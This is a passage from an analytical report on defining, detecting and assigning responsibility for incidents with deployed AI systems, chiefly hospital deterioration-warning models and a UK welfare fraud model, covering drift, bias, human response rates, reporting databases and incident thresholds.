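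*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, combining the FDA's MAUDE database with safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices. They had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had usage problems and 11 had software problems.

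Counting by device stops one faulty machine from dominating the results, which may be why use problems look so much more important here than in the early reports. The paper's claim that such problems "most often triggered recalls" is too strong, because its data show only that a device had both a usage problem and a recall, not that one led to the other. After adjustment for other factors, the recall rate was 3.3 times as high for devices with a usage problem, but the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7.

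Ren and colleagues found no report in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled. Those 22 were about half of all the recalled devices. The researchers searched by product and manufacturer name, which will have missed some reports, but a lack of reports in these databases is still poor evidence that a device works well.

### Hospital safety reports

Hospital staff see failures that never reach a regulator or a newspaper, but most hospitals designed their reporting forms for falls, infections and medication errors, and until recently few included questions about AI. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes US health systems that are adding a way to flag AI involvement and gathering the reports centrally. In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its national reporting network to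 AI errors and near misses. Pennic (2026) notes in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* that health care had no central way to track wrong AI outputs or how often they reach patients. These efforts have not yet produced counts that can be analysed.

An AI flag works only if the reporter knows that AI played a part. If the hospital's warning model sends a false alarm and a nurse stops an unnecessary treatment, the nurse knows the alarm came from the model and can tick the box. If the model misses a deteriorating patient, there is no alarm to connect the incident to the model, and the nurse will probably report a delay in recognising the patient's condition. The flagged reports will therefore contain too many false alarms and too few misses, although for this model the misses are more dangerous.

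Pooling the reports is also difficult. *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a review of research on hospital risk, identifies free-text descriptions and the lack of standard terms as obstacles to learning from reports. Coverage is incomplete too. *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* cites a global survey in which 32% of countries and 60% of health-care facilities took part in reporting systems for patient safety.

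### A test against mandatory vehicle reports

For most kinds of AI, there is no complete record of incidents to check press reports against. Self-driving cars in California are an exception. A company that tests them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. It must also report each year how many miles its cars drove autonomously, and the state penalises companies that don't comply.

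Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used this record to test the AI Incident Database. They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemiology and defined six for AI incidents, including "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". They then gave each month from January 2019 to February 2025 two phase labels, one based on the database's self-driving incidents and one based on the DMV's collisions.

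Two sets of labels will sometimes match by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the labels always match and 0 if they match only as often as expected by chance. The labels matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa was therefore (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062, which is almost no agreement beyond chance.

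Kappa slightly understates how well the database matches the DMV series, though the agreement is still poor. The study counts 85 months (though its dates span only 74), and in 46 of them the database had no incident, so the label was "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series never gets that label because companies reported a collision every month, so those 46 months could not have matched. In the other 39, the labels matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

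The two series also cover slightly different incidents. The database's vehicle incidents include crashes of Teslas under human supervision and some crashes outside California. Kappa compares labels for whole months, so it doesn't measure the share of collisions that the press reported. The raw counts are a rough guide to that share. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for late press reports raised the correlation only to 0.20.

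Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better than a formula. They read the database's reports and identified the arrival of a second large operator, Cruise, in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as turning points. This is a weak test because they already knew the industry's history, and it would be fairer to repeat it with readers who don't.

California's record is the only one of the four that could reveal drift directly, because a rise in collisions per mile could show that a company's cars were getting worse. But the record couldn't show whether the cause was a software update or a move to busier streets.

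### Why counts are not rates

The number of incidents in a database rises with how often people use AI systems, how often that use leads to harm, and how much of the harm somebody notices, connects with AI and reports.

At the ten hospitals whose shared model fell from 80% to 70% sensitivity over five months, the model missed 1,300 patients instead of the usual 1,000. If staff file a safety report for one missed patient in ten, a typical hospital would have 13 reports instead of 10, and nobody there would notice the difference. Someone who pooled the reports from all ten hospitals would see 130 instead of 100, an increase that chance would rarely produce. But 13 hospitals whose model stayed at 80% sensitivity would also file 130 reports. The analyst can't tell whether the model is getting worse or is just more widely used without knowing how many hospitals use it, and on how many patients.

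Incident counts alone cannot show whether risk is rising, but California's mileage figures make it possible to calculate an incident rate for self-driving cars. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed flat while the rate per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to more driving rather than worse safety. The fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so it is safer to say that the data show no sign of rising risk.

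The number of recorded incidents also depends on how much attention they get. Hoffmann warns that the press over-represents striking events and subjects of current debate. *A unified ontological and explainable framework for decoding AI risks* found a sharp increase in AI risk events in the news after 2013 and attributes part of it to the spread of the internet and mobile phones. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, adds that governments don't require reports of chatbot incidents and that most people have never heard of the databases that accept them.

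Late reports make recent months look safer than they were. The self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in a report, so a chart drawn in June will omit many incidents from that spring.

It can also be hard to tell from incident records whether AI was responsible. The 943 MAUDE reports that Babic and colleagues examined include two deaths, both involving users of the glucose monitor. In one case the family said the death had nothing to do with the device, and in the other nothing suggested that it did. Another report describes an injury after a heart scan analysis wrongly came back negative, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. Failing to attribute harm to AI is probably more common than wrongly blaming it, because a patient or a loan applicant may never learn that AI was involved. Software updates also make it harder to identify the cause. Sebin and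 Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 45% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received a new software version, and they note that the link between versions and reported problems is incomplete.

### Is drift rare or just invisible?

These records contain very few incidents that anyone has identified as drift. They would look much the same whether drift were rare or common, because the device database has no place to record it, hospital staff see one patient at a time, and the largest category in CSET's analysis mixes it with every other kind of error.

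Researchers who look directly for drift do find it, as they did with the veterans' risk score and the surgical models. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite a study of kidney-injury prediction in which performance drifted unevenly and updating the model helped. None of these findings began with an incident report. However, they come from a few models that researchers chose to study, and journals may prefer papers that report a decline.

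Harmful drift could still be rare. Most studies of drift measure only accuracy and don't follow patients, and errors don't necessarily lead to injuries. At 16 clinics in Kenya, reviewers checked 1,469 consultations supported by a language model and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes. Yet a randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after two weeks, and the researchers attributed no serious harm to the system. These were wrong outputs and not drift, but a model whose accuracy has declined could also make errors without measurably harming patients.

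On this evidence, drift is missing from incident records mostly because it goes unnoticed. We don't know whether drift often injures people, and we can't find out from incident records in their present form.

An audit could show whether incident records contain few harmful declines in model performance because such declines are rare or because they go unrecorded. Researchers would draw 100 deployed models at random from hospitals' inventories, compare each with its baseline using confirmed outcomes, and follow the patients affected by any decline. They would then look for the same events in the incident records. If they found 20 harmful declines and only one was on record, the records would be missing about 95% of them. If they found none in 100 models, the true share of models with harmful declines would probably be below 3%, and rarity would be the better explanation for the small number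 of records.

An audit of harmful drift would have to include hospitals that don't monitor their models. Hospitals that do are likely to catch a decline in performance before it hurts anyone, so auditing only them would underestimate how common harmful drift is.

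## How can an incident be defined for one particular use?

No law or database specifies how many missed patients are too many. Sebin and Karaman Sebin don't offer a universal number either, because acceptable error rates depend on the use, the patients' underlying risk, the staff available and what would happen without the system. The hospital has to set its own limits, and it should do so before anything goes wrong, because afterwards the people involved will have an interest in what those limits are.

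A workable order is:

1. State what the system is for, who uses it and whom it affects.
2. Record a baseline that the organisation is willing to accept.
3. Trace how a wrong output, or an ignored one, leads to harm.
4. Choose an indicator for drift, one for bias and one for human-AI interaction.
5. For each indicator, set a trigger, how long a change must last, and the limit at which it becomes an incident.
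6. Decide how to grade severity.
7. Name the person who decides.

A team that starts at step 4 will probably pick whatever its software already measures, such as patients' ages, and then find that nobody knows what a change in that measure means for patients.

### From the intended use to the harm

The hospital could describe its use in one sentence: the model warns nurses and doctors on adult wards that a patient is likely to deteriorate within a day, so that they can act in time. Deciding who can go home would be a different use. The model also affects patients who never trigger an alert. For a language model with many possible uses, *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) advises the team introducing it to define a range of uses and assess its safety and performance across that range.

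The baseline should cover the inputs as well as the results. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), writing for five radiology societies in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, suggest that departments record the characteristics of their input data when they accept a model. They also want departments to monitor the cases that the software fails to process. Suppose 5 of the hospital's 100 deteriorating patients never get a score because a blood test is missing, and the model flags 80% of the other 95. It then flags only 76 of the 100, so the hospital should count patients without a score as missed. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends breaking results down by technical conditions, such as the type of ECG machine, because changing equipment may be a dominant cause of drift.

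One month is too short for a baseline. If staff help 56 of 100 patients in the first month and 46 of 100 in a later one, the drop could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about seven patients per 100. Six months of data reduce the baseline's standard error to about two patients per 100. A silent run can measure sensitivity, but the hospital can measure how staff respond only once they see the alerts, so its first limits will be provisional.

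Sebin and Karaman Sebin trace the harm through five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the output, people's response to it, the decision that follows, and the harm. Suppose a new laboratory machine reports slightly lower values for one blood test. The model underestimates some patients' risk and sends no alert. A nurse who relies on alerts checks one of these patients less often, the doctor arrives four hours late, and the patient ends up in intensive care. If staff ignore a correct alert, the chain starts at the third stage and can lead to the same harm.

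The hospital can measure something at every stage, but only measurements from the later stages show whether patients were worse off. The incident limit should therefore be set at those stages, and the earlier measurements are more useful as triggers. Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their scheme in practice.

### Four levels

The hospital needs separate terms for an unusual event, an event it is investigating, an event it has confirmed, and an event it must report by law.

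| Level | Test | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Something looks unusual | Patients are older than last year, or a nurse reports strange scores |
| Event under investigation | A trigger goes off, or a reviewer can't explain a signal | Staff help 50 patients in a month instead of 56 |
| Incident | The investigation confirms a loss beyond the limit, or finds a fault that would cause one | Staff help only 46 patients a month for three months |
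| Legally reportable incident | The event meets a statutory definition | A patient dies, and a missed alert was a likely cause |

Alarms about a model's inputs belong at the first level. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated a month of daily checks on data that had not changed. The population stability index set off a false alarm on an average of 29 days out of 30 with 100 cases a day, and on fewer than two with 200. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month sees about 33 a day, so a daily check would probably produce a false alarm every day. A weekly check would cover about 230 patients and rarely produce one.

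An event can reach the fourth level without crossing the hospital's own limit. If a patient dies after a missed alert, the law may require a report even if the model's performance is still within that limit. The hospital should therefore check whether it must report as soon as an investigation opens, because the deadline may already be running. It should also record any reportable event as an incident.

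Many investigations will not find an incident. The hospital should keep those records too, because if investigators conclude three times in a year that chance was the cause, those cases may deserve another look.

### Ten patients a month

At baseline, staff act in time on 56 of the 100 patients who deteriorate each month, and the other 44 go without timely help. Suppose the hospital's senior doctors and nurses decide that it would be unacceptable for ten more patients a month to go without timely help. The limit is then 54 patients without timely help, which leaves 46 who are helped in time.

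The number helped is 100 × sensitivity × the response rate to correct alerts. If the response rate stays at 70%, the hospital reaches the limit when sensitivity falls to 46/70, or about 66%. If sensitivity stays at 80%, it reaches the limit when the response rate falls to 46/80, or about 58%.

Separate limits of 66% for sensitivity and 58% for the response rate would miss a combined loss. If sensitivity fell to 67% and the response rate to 59%, both would still be above their limits, but staff would help only about 40 patients. The limit should therefore apply to the number of patients helped, and the two rates should help to explain a loss.

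Counting the patients who go without timely help is also better than counting those who are helped. If 150 patients deteriorate in a month instead of 100, as in the example of the cancelled operations, and both rates stay the same, 66 go without timely help instead of 44, which is an incident under this definition. The number helped also rises, from 56 to 84, so counting only those patients would make the change look like an improvement.

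A monthly limit of ten patients can miss slow declines. In the earlier case where sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% over five months, staff helped 49 patients in the last month, seven fewer than they would have at 80%. The losses over the five months totalled 21 patients. A second limit of 20 patients in any six months would make that decline an incident in the fifth month. Chance alone would produce an apparent loss of 20 in about 5% of six-month periods, so the hospital would still have to look for a cause.

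No formula gives the limit of ten patients. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* argues that tolerances should follow from the intended use and the clinical harm, which leaves the judgement to people who know both. The advantage of stating the limit as a number of patients is that a ward nurse can challenge it.

### When should an investigation start?

With 100 cases a month, the number of patients helped varies by about five through chance, so a loss of ten is about two standard errors. An unchanged system would produce a month with 46 or fewer about once in three years. But in nearly half of all months, a trigger at 46 would miss a system whose true average had fallen to 46, so the trigger has to be stricter than the limit. The table shows what happens if the hospital investigates when staff help an average of 50 patients or fewer.

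| Average taken over | Chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of detecting a fall to 46 | Extra patients without help by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 82% | 10 |
| 2 months | 5% | 89% | 20 |
| 3 months | 2% | 93% | 30 |

The hospital can use the two ends of the table for different decisions. It can start reviewing records after one bad month, accepting about three false alarms every two years. It should wait for three months of data before declaring an incident from the numbers alone, but it can declare one sooner if the investigator finds a cause, such as the new laboratory machine.

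Counting the patients helped takes time because someone must judge which alerts were correct. An easier trigger is the number of patients who deteriorate, which the hospital can get from its ordinary records. If timely help always prevents deterioration, as the example assumes, these are the patients who went without it. This count also depends on how many patients were at risk that month, so it varies more. It would reach 54 about once a year even if the system had not changed.

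Stricter triggers miss more real changes, but sometimes only a few more. Roy and colleagues tried three limits for a CUSUM chart in 48 simulations covering 16 diseases, with an artificial shift in each. Doubling the limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11 and detected shifts from 41 to 38. The average delay before detection rose from about 1.5 monitoring periods to 2.9. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on what happens to patients during the added delay. Singh also reports that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but the study's detailed results show the same number with and without the stricter threshold.

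*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* separates the detection of a shift in the data from a test of whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance. The system passes the second test as long as

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

where M₀ is performance at baseline, M₁ is performance now and τ is the largest acceptable drop. This is the right question to ask, but a conventional significance test gives the system the benefit of the doubt. With three months of data and a tolerance of ten patients, the hospital would have to see an average loss of about 15 a month before it could be 95% confident that the true loss was more than ten. Patients would bear the cost of that caution. A best estimate of ten, after someone has checked the records, should be enough.

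For smaller groups, the hospital has to open an inquiry even earlier, long before it has proof, because a group with ten cases a month takes ten months to reach 100. The trigger could be the model missing ten or more of the group's patients in three months.

The hospital's definition could then look like this.

| Indicator | Baseline | Opens an investigation | Makes it an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
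| Patients without timely help | 44 a month | 50 or more in a month | 10 more a month over three months, or 20 more within six months |
| Drift: deteriorating patients the model misses | 20 of 100 | 28 or more in a month | A loss beyond the limits in the first row |
| Interaction: timely responses to correct alerts | 56 of 80 | 48 or fewer in a month | A loss beyond the limits in the first row |
| Bias: missed patients in a group with ten cases a month | 2 of 10 | 10 or more in three months | A fault that affects the group, or a rate clearly beyond the group's limit |
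| Anything else that worries staff | None | Any report that the reviewer can't explain | The reviewer's judgement, with written reasons |

The triggers for drift and interaction would each go off by chance in about 3% of months. With one small group to monitor, the whole scheme would lead to two or three unnecessary investigations a year, which a hospital could manage. Monitoring ten such groups would add about two more a year, so the hospital should choose its groups with some care.

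### Severity and the right to decide

Whether something is an incident and how bad it is are separate questions. Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, grades its AI-related safety events as harm, mitigated harm or near miss, according to Joyce and colleagues. These grades suit an event with one patient. A five-month decline may include all three, so the hospital should grade it by the worst outcome. It should also record how many patients were affected and whether the decline is continuing, because an ongoing near miss can be more urgent than a past injury.

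Joyce and colleagues recommend naming the people responsible for each tool and, if possible, keeping the team that oversees it separate from the team that runs it. At the hospital, a senior nurse might be responsible for the workflow and a data scientist for the model, while a patient-safety officer decides whether an event is an incident. The officer must also be able to act on that decision. *AI in Long-Term Care* lists "responsibility without authority" as one way a response to alerts can fail, and a response to incidents can fail in the same way.

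The threshold for switching the model off should be different from the threshold for an incident. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, and says that retraining should follow an investigation of the cause. With 46 patients helped, the hospital has an incident, but switching the model off could deprive those 46 of timely help too. The stop threshold depends on how many patients the staff would help without the model. Brady and colleagues advise institutions to decide in advance how they will work while they look for the cause, and the hospital can't set a sensible stop threshold until it has decided this.

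### A second use: checking welfare payments

The same steps lead to a very different definition for a system that selects people for checks. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to assess requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. The model refers high-risk requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. According to the fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department made 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025.

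The system is meant to find fraud, but the people most at risk of harm are honest applicants who need money before their first full payment. They may face an unnecessary check or a wrongful refusal. If this happens more often to one group, that group is also being treated unfairly. Missed fraud costs public money, so the department will want to monitor it too, but it needs a separate limit.

DWP learns whether a request was fraudulent only if somebody checks it. If it checked only the requests that the model selected, it would know nothing about the rest. So it also sends staff a random control group of requests, without telling them the risk score or that a model made the referral. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could similarly read a random selection of the X-rays that the software had classified as normal. A lender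 would find this harder, because it would have to lend money to people it expects to default.

DWP says that its model is around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. If this means that referred requests are three times as likely to be fraudulent, there is a simple relation:

share of fraud caught = 3 × share of requests referred

A model that refers 5% of requests would catch 15% of the fraud, and one that refers 20% would catch 60%. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the real one, because DWP withheld the scale of the model's use from its later transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

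To assess fairness, DWP calculates the ratio between each group's referral rate and the largest group's, and does the same for the share of referrals that staff confirm as fraudulent. It calls a ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 "notable". When a group has both a higher referral rate and a higher share of confirmed referrals, DWP treats this as a sign that the model is working.

This test can miss the harm to honest applicants. Suppose the model refers 10% of group A and 15% of group B, and staff find fraud in 20% of group A's referrals and 25% of group B's. Both ratios are above one, so the model looks good. But staff have investigated 8% of group A's applicants and about 11% of group B's without finding fraud. The test also depends on the staff's decisions. If they refuse group B too readily, more of group B's referrals will look correct, and the model will pass because of the staff's bias. The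 control group doesn't solve this, since the same staff judge it. A second reviewer who can't see the applicant's group could check a sample of refusals.

The band also ignores scale. If 200,000 people in a group apply and the model wrongly refers 6% of them, compared with 5% in the largest group, the ratio is 1.2, which is inside the band. Yet 2,000 more people face an unnecessary check than if the rates were equal. A better definition would limit both the ratio and the number of people affected.

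In DWP's results for 2024–25, non-UK nationals were more likely than UK nationals to be referred, but their referrals were no more likely to end in refusal. This alone doesn't prove bias, because a single cut-off can produce the same pattern when fraud is more common in one group. The finding on age is more worrying, because the model referred people in some age groups more often than in the comparison group and was right less often. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for those age groups and decided to retrain it, but kept it in use and described its concerns about discrimination as minimal.

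The age result was an incident by the standard used here, because the model's errors fell more heavily on people of certain ages and the department had to investigate and act. Classifying it as an incident would not have obliged DWP to switch the model off. The harm may also have been small, because the median extra delay was one day for referred applicants whose requests staff then approved. But this figure excludes anyone whom staff wrongly refused, and a median does not show how long the longest delays were.

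Disparities can't be checked against a limit for groups on which there is too little data. DWP requires answers from at least 70% of applicants before it analyses a characteristic from its equality survey. Too few of the high-risk applicants had answered, so age was the only legally protected characteristic it could examine. An internal analysis from February 2024 had covered more characteristics and found significant disparities for age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. A definition for this use should count missing data as grounds for an incident. Otherwise a department could record fewer incidents because it had lost the ability to measure a group.

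### Can an organisation set its limits to avoid incidents?

DWP chose the ratios, the band and the comparison groups, and then judged its own model. The campaign group Big Brother Watch read internal DWP analyses and reached a very different conclusion. Its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says that the model shows "consistent, statistically significant bias". Both descriptions could fit the same figures, because with almost a million requests a year even a small difference can be statistically significant. The dispute is over how large a difference is acceptable, and DWP set that limit itself.

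Wording can have the same effect as a limit. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that an MP asked in October how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and the rates for each protected group. The minister gave no rates and replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances model does refer requests to staff, who look for fraud. The minister's answer seems to depend on what counts as a claim, an investigation or a direct referral.

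The best protection is to set limits early and state them as numbers of people affected. If the hospital's managers want to raise the six-month limit from 20 patients to 30, someone can point out that up to 20 more patients a year could go without timely help before the hospital has to call it an incident. A change stated that way is much harder to approve without scrutiny than a new AUROC threshold. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing another model, which picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making the decisions. DWP could publish its limits before using that model more widely.

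Resetting the baseline regularly can keep a gradual decline from counting as an incident. Suppose the number of patients staff help each month falls by three every year, from 56 to 47 over three years, and the hospital adopts the latest figure as its new baseline every January. Measured against the current baseline, the loss never exceeds 18 patients in six months, so it never reaches either limit. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating triggers and baselines regularly and logging each decision. That makes sense for triggers, which have to keep up with changes in the data, but the hospital should also keep the original baseline and compare against it every year.

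This will not stop an organisation that is determined to hide a problem, but it leaves a dated record of what the organisation promised. Legal duties still apply, whatever the local limit is.

### What about failures nobody expected?

The hospital's table sets limits only for things that somebody thought to count. Suppose a nurse notices that patients who arrive from another ward have no score for their first six hours. If few of them deteriorate in that time, the monthly figures will not change much. The hospital will learn about the gap only if the nurse has somewhere to report it.

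The open category in the last row of the table exists for this. A report in this category should require very little, perhaps just the patient, the time and what seemed wrong. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for outputs that look inaccurate or strange. A thumbs-down is only a signal, so the hospital can accept hundreds of them without opening an incident for each. But someone has to read them and look for similar reports.

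Automatic filtering can undo the benefit. Hospitals and suppliers often need to merge duplicate alerts so that staff aren't overwhelmed, but Sidhu and colleagues say the rules for suppressing alerts must never hide a new type of anomaly. This is hard to guarantee because software that groups similar reports may put an unfamiliar problem in the familiar group it most resembles. A reviewer could read a random sample of the merged reports each month.

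Duke Health keeps a separate store for concerns that aren't safety events, such as problems with usability, fairness or workflow. This provides a place to record small complaints, but fairness is an odd thing to include. Joyce and colleagues themselves argue that bias should count as a patient-safety risk. If a nurse reports that the model seems to miss patients who speak little English, that report should go to the same reviewer as a missed alert.

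### Should every hospital use the same definition?

Local limits make incident counts difficult to compare. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 deteriorating patients a month and normally help 56 of them, and each has only a monthly limit on how far that number may fall. The first sets its limit at ten and helps eight fewer patients than normal. The second sets its limit at five and helps six fewer. Only the second has an incident, although the first is doing worse.

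A common limit would solve this for two similar hospitals with the same model. It would work badly across different uses, because missing ten patients a month is more serious for a sepsis alert than for a tool that schedules eye tests. Even with the same model, a hospital with spare nurses may cope with misses that would be dangerous elsewhere.

Common fields are a better solution. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a list for health care that includes the product version, the user's response, the affected group and, where possible, the number of people exposed. Sidhu and colleagues offer a general template in which reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Reporters describe what the system did, without explaining it, before they address causes. They can also choose "other" for harms that aren't listed. A shared set of fields drawn from both could look like this for the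 five-month decline.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Ward warning model, version 3.2 |
| Intended and actual use | Alerts to ward staff, used as intended |
| Start | March (estimated) |
| Detection | 4 August (known) |
| End | Unknown |
| What the system did | Missed 30 of 100 deteriorating patients in July; baseline 20 |
| What people did | Acted in time on 49 of 70 correct alerts |
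| People exposed | About 1,000 patients a month |
| Effect | 21 more patients without timely help over five months (estimated) |
| Groups affected | No difference found, but small groups uncertain |
| Severity | Harm to at least one patient |
| Suspected cause | New laboratory equipment |
| Seen before? | No |

An analyst could compare this record with one from any hospital that used the same fields, even if the two hospitals had set different limits. "Unknown" is a useful entry for the start date, because people required to give an exact date for a gradual decline will invent one. The template's end date marks when the system returned to normal working, but patients may still be suffering the effects after that.

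Shared fields won't help much if hospitals share only their incidents. In the comparison above, the hospital that lost eight patients a month would have no incidents to share. Hospitals with the same model should also exchange their monthly figures, including those from months without an incident. The supplier could then propose a default limit for that model, based on what most hospitals achieve. A hospital that wanted a looser limit would have to explain why.

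## Who finds these incidents, and how are they handled?

A hospital can fill in an incident record only if somebody notices the event and the evidence still exists. Usually several people each have part of that evidence. Suppose the hospital's new laboratory machine starts reporting slightly lower values. The laboratory staff know the machine is new, the supplier knows how the model treats low values, a nurse knows one patient deteriorated without a warning, and the patient's family knows the doctor came late. None of them alone has much reason to suspect the model.

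| Who | Can usually see | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | How it built the model, what each update changed, complaints from other customers | Patients' outcomes, what staff did, local changes in equipment |
| Deployer | Local records, outcomes and workflow | Details of the training data and updates, other hospitals' experience |
| Front-line staff | The output, the patient and the circumstances | The pattern across many cases |
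| Affected people | What happened to them | Whether AI played a part, how others fared |

In health care, patients and their families are often the first to notice harm. Joyce and colleagues point out that they are less likely to notice harm from AI, because patients rarely see the tools a hospital uses. Staff see the outputs but miss many errors. Healthcare Innovation quotes Raj Ratwani, who directs a human-factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, on simulations in which doctors received AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it.

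### The responsibility vacuum

In many hospitals, nobody has the job of piecing together the evidence of an incident, which Owens and colleagues call a "responsibility vacuum". They interviewed 21 people, all but two in the US: ten clinical informaticists, five experts in law, policy or ethics, three computer scientists and three clinicians. The researchers found no example of a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI models, even at large academic centres.

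Interviewees often thought the work was someone else's job. One computer scientist doubted that machine-learning researchers should check how a model performs in a hospital, but thought the hospital's IT team was already overwhelmed by old software. A legal expert worried that hospitals would leave the job to doctors, and compared this to taking every footballer off the field except the goalkeeper.

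Front-line staff can notice a problem without recognising a pattern. One informaticist imagined a nurse who sees a tool work badly for a middle-aged Muslim woman, and another nurse who sees something similar a few months later. Each case would look like a one-off, and nobody would connect them. Another interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system, which was not an AI model, produced wrong results for six months. Any AI model that used those results would have received bad data throughout. The institution found out only because a researcher thought the data made no sense.

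Owens and colleagues argue that some of this ignorance is strategic, because an institution may escape liability for harm it never knew about. The interviews support only part of this argument. Interviewees knew about drift and bias, and some feared being "left behind" if they slowed down. But they also described shortages of staff and money, which would also lead to a lack of monitoring, and none of those quoted describes an institution avoiding measurement to escape liability. The sample was small and recruited partly through personal contacts.

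One interviewee suggested copying the rules for US hospital laboratories. Each certified laboratory must appoint a director and check tests locally, even if a regulator has already approved them. A similar director for AI would at least give nurses someone to call about an odd case.

### How radiologists check their tools

Radiology has more approved AI products than any other medical field, but in one study even radiologists interested in AI had little experience of monitoring it. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with ten radiologists in Europe and six in the US, held between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI at the time, mostly because their projects were still in early testing, so the study is weak evidence that radiologists neglect monitoring.

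The most common method was to manually compare the AI's results on old cases with the radiologists' reports. This works poorly if the radiologists saw the AI's answer before they wrote their reports. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 scans out of 100, and the radiologists accept four of the wrong answers. The comparison will find only six errors. If the radiologists become less careful and accept eight, the comparison will find only two, and the AI will seem to have improved.

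Some departments have a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. One radiologist objected that people tend to click when the AI is wrong and not when it is right. For example, if the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and radiologists click on half of the wrong results and a tenth of the correct ones, 25 of the 120 clicks will report errors. The apparent error rate is then 21%, about four times the true rate of 5%. The clicks are still a good way to find cases worth reading.

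Interviewees complained most often about lack of time. They also complained that hospitals record patients' ethnicity poorly, that privacy rules restrict what a supplier can see, and that nobody has defined an "AI adverse event". One radiologist had received no advice from the supplier on monitoring its product. Most interviewees thought suppliers and hospitals should share responsibility, and several thought hospitals should take more of it because they owe patients a duty of care. Chow and colleagues chose people with experience of AI or an interest in it, and the interviewer, who worked for a radiology AI company, already knew nine of them.

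### The same questions outside health care

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, found similar confusion across government and industry. It draws on three workshops, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and a review of 87 papers. Attendees asked who should monitor a system, who should resolve an incident, and who has the power to act when monitoring finds a problem.

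The report sorts monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether the service runs consistently
- human factors: how people and the system interact
- security: attacks and misuse
- compliance: laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts: wider effects on people and society

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the researchers identified more kinds of problem in this category than in the others. Rao and colleagues suggest that this "could signal" that human-factors monitoring is relatively underexplored. The comparison can't prove that, because different attendees or papers might have given a different balance. But the suggestion fits other evidence, such as how rarely studies measure whether clinicians rely on AI at the right times.

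The categories would separate failures that an investigator needs to consider together. Drift belongs mainly under functionality, and ineffective human-AI interaction under human factors. The report's category for large-scale impacts includes an attendee's question about groups that suffer more adverse events. If a new laboratory machine made the model less accurate for one group, an organisation that gave each category to a different team could treat this as two unrelated problems.

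### Dividing the work

Sebin and Karaman Sebin sensibly propose that developers be responsible for the model's data, versions and known limitations, and hospitals for local testing, workflow, monitoring and incident response. Clinicians need time to check outputs and the authority to overrule them, so a hospital that provides neither can't count clinicians as a safeguard.

Contracts can work against this division. Ratwani says that suppliers' contracts for electronic health records typically leave liability with the hospital, and sees the same happening with AI. A supplier that isn't liable for an incident has less reason to help investigate it. Hospitals can ask for that help in the contract, along with notice of updates and access to earlier versions.

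In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on using AI. *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* (Becker's Hospital Review) lists seven elements, including voluntary reporting of safety events. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), hospitals should include AI incidents in their existing reporting systems and send confidential reports, without identifying details, to independent bodies. They should also ask suppliers for data on bias and carry out regular bias audits.

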